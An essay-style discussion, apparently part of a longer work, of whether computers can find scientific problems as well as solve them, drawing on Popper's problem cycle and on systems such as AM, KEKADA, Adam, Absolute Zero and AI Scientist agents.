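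Searle would answer that the numbers are about a board only for the person using the probes. But only certain changes to them produce the right moves, so the structure doesn't depend on an observer. The theories of meaning still have to explain what makes that structure about Othello. This is awkward because, in one version of the experiment, a program generated the training games by making random legal moves, so the only board those games were played on was another pattern inside a computer.

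## Whether computers can generate problems as well as solve them

The Othello network learned its own way to keep track of the board, but Li's team chose its task, which was to predict moves. People also chose the physics problems, the orbits and the clock sums. Someone who understands a subject usually answers other people's questions about it and also notices things that nobody has explained yet.

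### Popper's scheme

Popper described the growth of knowledge as a cycle:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, and TT is a tentative theory proposed to solve it. EE is error elimination, in which people test and criticise the theory, and P₂ is the new problem this leaves them with. For example, when astronomers failed to find the unseen planet that was supposed to be disturbing Mercury's orbit, they were left with the deeper problem of whether Newton's law was wrong.

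A new problem can also come from a theory's unintended consequences. One of Popper's favourite examples was arithmetic. People invented the counting numbers, but nobody decided that some of them would be prime. That followed from the invention, and so did the problem of how the primes are spread out. Popper thought such problems exist before anyone notices them. He assigned them to World 3, his name for the products of human thought, such as theories, problems and works of art. World 1 consists of physical things and World 2 of experiences.

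A computer can work out the consequences of an idea and compare a prediction with a measurement. There is no obvious reason why it couldn't also take the last step of the cycle.

### What Popper wrote about computers

Popper discussed computers in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. Popper's answer to whether computers can think, quoted in McMullin's 1992 doctoral thesis, was "without hesitation that they cannot". Popper predicted that nobody would build an electronic computer with conscious experiences. He called the computer a "glorified pencil", a tool that makes its user cleverer.

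Popper conceded much more about what computers might do. Turing had challenged doubters to specify some way in which people are superior to computers, so that he could build a computer to refute them. Popper advised them not to try, because a programmer could turn any sufficiently precise specification into a program. Likewise, if someone could say exactly what finding a good problem involves, a programmer could make a computer do it. Without such a description, it is hard to test the claim that computers can't find good problems.

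In the chapter *Materialism Criticized*, Popper writes a dialogue between a materialist and an opponent who shares Popper's views. The opponent points out that computers follow the laws of logic because people designed them to. A computer that breaks down and makes a logical mistake falls short of a standard that we can't find by examining the faulty machine. Popper later remarks in passing that computers "will always be differently programmed if used to solve different problems". This fits his comparison of a computer to a pencil, since people have the problems and use computers to solve them.

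Popper also argued that minds can't be purely physical, because an undiscovered problem or proof can affect the physical world, but only through a mind that grasps it. For example, a mathematician suspects that a theorem has a new proof, searches for it and publishes it. McMullin objects that the argument is circular, because it assumes that no physical thing, such as a brain, could grasp a problem directly. This objection is stronger now that computers search for and find unknown proofs. Popper could reply that the people who built and guided the programs did the grasping, but that is hard to defend for a proof that none of them fully understands.

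### Whether creating knowledge is all or nothing

Some followers of Popper's view of knowledge, which they call critical rationalism, go further than he did. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong that draws on Deutsch, argues that anything able to create some knowledge can create any knowledge that it is possible to create. On this view, people can create knowledge but dogs cannot, because dogs only adjust abilities that evolution gave them. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, cannot either, because its programmers did all the creative work.

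The post argues for this by comparison with computers. Washing machines contain general-purpose chips because making and programming one is easier than making a partly universal chip. Guessing and criticising likewise work on any subject, and the post holds that a version restricted to a few would be harder to build. AI would therefore acquire the ability all at once.

Readers of the post offered counterexamples. One cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from their rules. A defender answered that AlphaZero couldn't write poetry or design dog toys, and that its programmers had to know self-play would work for games. Another reader mentioned Adam, a robot that studies yeast. The defender said that anything able to generate ideas, test them and run experiments could in theory also run a nail salon.

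Adam is a good test of that claim. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions happen in yeast but not which genes were responsible. Adam guessed which genes were involved, chose experiments that would distinguish between its guesses, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each guess. King (2026), who created Adam, describes it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Adam could generate ideas and test them, but its design would not let it do unrelated work, such as running a business.

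The fact that Adam's programmers supplied the logic in which it expressed its guesses doesn't show that Adam created nothing. People also start with a language and theories that they got from others, and by the same reasoning very few of them would have created any knowledge.

It is also hard to credit a program's discoveries to programmers who didn't know about them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, on its successor AlphaGo Zero. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard patterns of opening play that people had developed over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for patterns of its own, which professional players now study. The programmers had given it a goal and a way to learn, but they couldn't have given it the new patterns.

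*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) defends a more careful version of the all-or-nothing view, in which any two general intelligences could in principle recreate each other's explanations, though one might be far slower. Thomas argues that language models aren't general in this sense. Training adjusts a model's parameters, but the model's design limits which models training can produce. If none of those can correct some error, more training won't help. Thomas compares a language model to a pocket calculator, which can perform only the operations its makers built in.

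The comparison leaves out what a model can write. Turing's universal machine also has a fixed design, but it can run any program placed in its memory. Similarly, a language model can use its text to invent a term, state a theory that uses it and reason from that theory. A fixed family of networks therefore doesn't imply a fixed set of theories. Thomas's stronger point is that after training, a model's mistakes usually don't change its parameters, so it may correct an error in one conversation and repeat it in the next. An agent that keeps notes can avoid some of these repeated errors.

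Thomas allows for differences in speed, which also makes the all-or-nothing view less important than it sounds. If two systems could discover the same things but one would need a billion years, the difference in speed matters far more in practice than the shared ability.

### Asking a question and having a problem

A three-line program can generate a question that nobody has asked before, such as what the product of two particular fifty-digit numbers is, but hardly anyone would care about the answer. Choosing a question worth asking is much harder, but it doesn't require wanting to know the answer. The editor of a children's science magazine might pick excellent questions about volcanoes while finding volcanoes dull. By contrast, a vet whose own cat has unexpectedly stopped eating wants to know why, and she will keep looking for the reason until she finds it or gives up.

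Researchers often discuss the choice of questions using Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. As Ting and colleagues explain it, a well-structured problem, such as solving a set of equations, has a clear goal, a known kind of method and an unambiguous test of success. With an ill-structured problem, someone has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. Ting and colleagues think much of the difficulty of research lies there, and report that experienced researchers often find AI poor at it.

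Simon thought the boundary was vague. In 1973 he gave the example of an architect designing a house. The client's wishes don't determine what would count as a good design, but the architect breaks the job into smaller problems, such as where the stairs should go, and each is fairly well structured by the time she works on it. Simon saw no reason to think that a computer would need an entirely new kind of process to do the same.

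In 2024 Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman called solving well-defined problems the "easy" problem of AI for science and coming up with new ones the "hard" problem. In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) summarise the hard problem as identifying the relevant phenomena and deciding what conditions a theory of them must meet, decisions that depend partly on taste.

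Aguilar and Aguirre try to mechanize part of this process. They reconstruct Albert Einstein's route to the relativity of time as a switch between an assumption and a conclusion. Physicists had assumed that everyone shares the same time, and drew conclusions about how fast light should appear to move. Einstein instead assumed that everyone measures the same speed of light, and asked what followed about time. Aguilar and Aguirre express this switch in formal rules and model it with a computer program. Their work suggests that a computer can change a question by following a rule, but Aguilar and Aguirre already knew which change would lead to relativity.

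### AM and KEKADA

Computers were generating problems long before language models. In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM to explore mathematics. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, most of them about sets, and some 250 heuristics for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and worked on the one with the highest score.

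One of AM's heuristics was to examine extreme cases. After AM developed the ideas of number and divisor, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first is a basic theorem of arithmetic, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742.

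Lenat hadn't told AM to study primes, so it both generated questions and picked some good ones. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the program. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's published account didn't match what the program did. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success partly to the programming language Lisp. AM created concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and they argued that Lisp is so close to mathematics that these changes often produced something meaningful.

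That was an inductive bias, and it stopped helping as AM moved further from its starting concepts. The program ran out of interesting things to do. King says the challenge AM addressed, how a machine can invent concepts its designers never specified, is still unresolved.

AM found problems in the consequences of its ideas, while KEKADA, a program that Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, found them in failed predictions. They designed it to reproduce the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea. Krebs added various substances to slices of liver and measured how much urea the slices produced.

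KEKADA chose experiments of this kind, and people gave it the results. It predicted the result of each experiment beforehand. When it tried the amino acid ornithine together with ammonia, the amount of urea was far higher than predicted. KEKADA then made this unexpected result its new problem. It had heuristics for investigating such results, such as checking whether similar substances had the same effect. It followed much the same path as Krebs and concluded that ornithine helps to produce urea without being used up.

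In Popper's scheme, this is the step from error elimination to a new problem. However, Kulkarni and Simon had studied Krebs's work in detail before they wrote the heuristics, so KEKADA's success doesn't show that it would have found the right problem in a field whose history they didn't know.

### A model that sets its own tasks

In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, a method in which one language model invents tasks and learns by solving them. Every task involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a word and keep only the first, third and fifth letters of the result. The input "planet" becomes "tenalp", and the output is "tnl".

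The model can turn this into three tasks. In the first, the solver gets the program and the input and has to find the output, which it can do by deduction. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce that output. "Planet" is one answer, and "lanet" is another. In the third, it gets several inputs with their outputs and has to find the program, which requires induction.

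Training repeats these steps:

1. Acting as the proposer, the model sees some earlier tasks and writes a new one that differs from them.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses forbidden commands or gives different outputs when run twice.
3. Acting as the solver, the model attempts the task.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, using one reward for the solver and another for the proposer.

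The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates the fraction of attempts that succeed, s:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
proposer's reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts. Then s = 2/8 = 0.25, and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With six successes, the reward would be 0.25. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed, because the solver has little to learn from a task it can already do. It is also zero if they all fail, because the solver never finds a right answer to learn from. The highest reward, 0.875, is for a task that the solver solves only once.

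Zhao's team started the process with a single program that returned its input. After this training, which used only programs, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.1% on a set of mathematics tests, up from 23.9%. Its average on programming tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size trained on problems that people had selected. However, the model had already been trained on a large amount of human writing and code.

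Most of the improvement came from practising on many new tasks with reliable answers, rather than from learning to propose better tasks. When the researchers trained only the solver, the overall score fell by only about 1.4 points. The proposer's reward also measures only how hard a task is for this particular solver, so a program with many pointless steps could earn as much reward as one that illustrates a deep fact about numbers.

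Theorem provers can learn in a similar way from conjectures they invent. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues trained a system that started with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. It looked for conjectures that were hard for it but still provable, so as it got better at proving, it had to find harder ones.

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma used a related method in 2025 with proofs in Lean. Their model took a known theorem, wrote a related conjecture and tried to prove it. Training favoured conjectures that the model could prove only occasionally. It also favoured those that resembled the unproved statements in a large collection called LeanWorkbook, so people had indirectly decided which new conjectures were relevant. The system eventually proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

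### How well AI chooses scientific problems

An AI Scientist, as King uses the term, is a system that forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment and revises them to fit the results. Some recent systems do this entirely on computers. One of the best known, The AI Scientist (2024), uses language models to propose an idea for machine-learning research, write and run the code, and write a paper on the results. Aguilar and Aguirre report that its new ideas often come from splitting a variable in two, changing a step in the processing or adding a component. Much human research is like this too, but it falls somewhat short of what Battleday and Gershman meant by the hard problem. King, who expects AI to transform science, still thinks people are better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

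Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that current systems fail at choosing problems because of how they are built and used. Their main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A program can generate candidate materials that conduct ions well, but the material must also be cheap to manufacture and stable where it touches the battery's other parts. Somebody has to decide which of these requirements is now holding the field back, and the program works from that decision. Researchers tend to choose whatever is easy to measure, because learning systems need numbers to optimise.

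Bisht and colleagues support this with Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. This is evidence about how people choose problems when they have AI tools, not about what an AI system would choose by itself.

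Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading language models to suggest scientific hypotheses and got similar suggestions. This could be a serious weakness, since research benefits from people trying different things, but the suggestions might also have been similar because some ideas were clearly better. Ding and Li found in 2025 that language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that warranted abandoning a hypothesis. KEKADA, by contrast, could respond to unexpected results because its programmers had made it generate predictions.

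Bisht and colleagues also mention Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That may be so, but many chemists rejected it too, and Shechtman waited 29 years for a Nobel Prize. The example shows how hard it is for people as well as AI to recognise a good anomaly.

AI does better at choosing experiments once it has a research goal. Adam chose its own experiments on yeast, and a second robot, Eve, did the same in the search for new drugs. Eve tested chemical compounds and used what it learned from the results to choose what to test next. King says that Eve led to today's self-driving laboratories, which repeat this cycle in fields such as chemistry and materials science.

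People chose what Adam and Eve would study, so these robots don't show that a machine can find an important research goal. But choosing the next experiment means deciding which smaller question is worth asking, much as Simon's architect does, so AI has some of this judgement. Ting and colleagues add that scientists have always had to choose ideas partly by how much they cost to investigate. If AI makes some projects very cheap, scientists may choose those even when other questions matter more.

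### A new problem in joint research

In *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior*, Yin (2026) describes how an AI widened a problem that a physicist had given it. The research concerned rows of tiny magnets. In the simplest version, each magnet points up (+1) or down (−1) and affects its nearest neighbours and the magnets two places away. The effects over two places make the calculations harder.

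One way around this is to write a new row with +1 wherever two neighbouring magnets agree and −1 wherever they differ. For example, the row +1, −1, −1, +1 becomes −1, +1, −1. Multiplying the first two numbers in the new row gives −1, which shows that the first and third magnets in the old row differ. An effect between magnets two places apart in the old row therefore becomes an effect between neighbours in the new one, and the old effect between neighbours becomes an outside field acting separately on each magnet in the new row.

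Physicists have known this since 1969. In 1990 two of them argued that nobody could derive the same kind of translation for magnets that can point in any direction in three-dimensional space, because the result of two rotations depends on their order. Yin's AI collaborator found a translation that uses reflections and avoids the difficulty.

The AI then recognised that the result was more general than Yin's original problem. The proof depends only on the angles between the magnets, so it works for any formula that relates those angles to the strength of the effect. Yin later noticed that the same proof also works when the formula varies along the row.

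Yin describes the AI's contribution as lying outside the "active hypothesis space", meaning the ideas Yin was considering. Only Yin can say what those were, and this is a single case that Yin also judged. The case is still a good example of what Popper meant by a problem that nobody intended, because the proof had consequences that neither collaborator had planned, and each of them noticed one. It also fits Bisht and colleagues' view that mathematics is easier for autonomous AI than laboratory science, because a proof can be checked quickly.

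### Whose problem it is

Someone might accept all this and still object that a problem generated by a computer is a problem only for the people who read it. On this view, KEKADA's question about ornithine was Krebs's question, and the program printed it without being puzzled. Searle would say the same, since he thought a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality.

Popper's own philosophy doesn't support the objection as it stands. He imagined a computer printing books of logarithms that sit in libraries for years, and said that every figure in them is objective knowledge even if nobody ever looks at it, as long as someone could understand the book. By the same reasoning, a computer could print a real problem that nobody ever reads. But this shows only that the problem exists without a reader. It doesn't show that the computer has the problem, any more than storing books shows that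 a library has the problems in them.

A better reply starts from Popper's account of how problems arise. He gave the example of someone who comes upon an unexpected step while walking, realises only then that they had expected level ground, and has to correct their expectations. Popper thought that one could have a problem without being aware of it. He said that an amoeba solves problems too, and that Einstein differed from it mainly in consciously looking for his own errors. KEKADA had an expectation about urea, the expectation failed, and the failure changed what it did next. It therefore seems to have had a problem in Popper's sense, whether or not anybody read its output.

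This might be too broad. A thermostat also responds when the temperature differs from its setting, but it responds the same way every time and has no theory to give up or new question to investigate. A language model in training makes an imperfect prediction at nearly every token, and backpropagation adjusts its parameters without the model forming any question about what went wrong. An agent that records what it expects from an experiment, gets a different result and changes its plan to find out why is much closer to KEKADA.

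In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) proposes requirements that make a similar distinction. A creative machine must identify the conflict that makes its proposal necessary, observe the consequences of acting on that proposal, and then reconsider what the problem is. Zeng doesn't require the machine to be conscious, and allows people to assign its goals.

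The remaining difference is that people and amoebas have something at stake. An amoeba that can't solve its problems dies, and Popper thought that problems first appeared with life. KEKADA had nothing to lose if the effect of ornithine remained unexplained. A mathematician's life doesn't depend on Goldbach's conjecture either, but she may care about it, and caring may well require consciousness. If so, a computer without consciousness couldn't have a problem in the way the vet with the sick cat does. It could still detect that a prediction had failed and investigate until it made a discovery.

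In practice, how an agent responds to a surprise unrelated to its assigned task may matter more. A chemist trying to improve a battery sometimes puts it aside for a month to find out why one measurement came out wrong. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing the tasks people give it is more likely to treat the measurement as noise and keep working on the battery.
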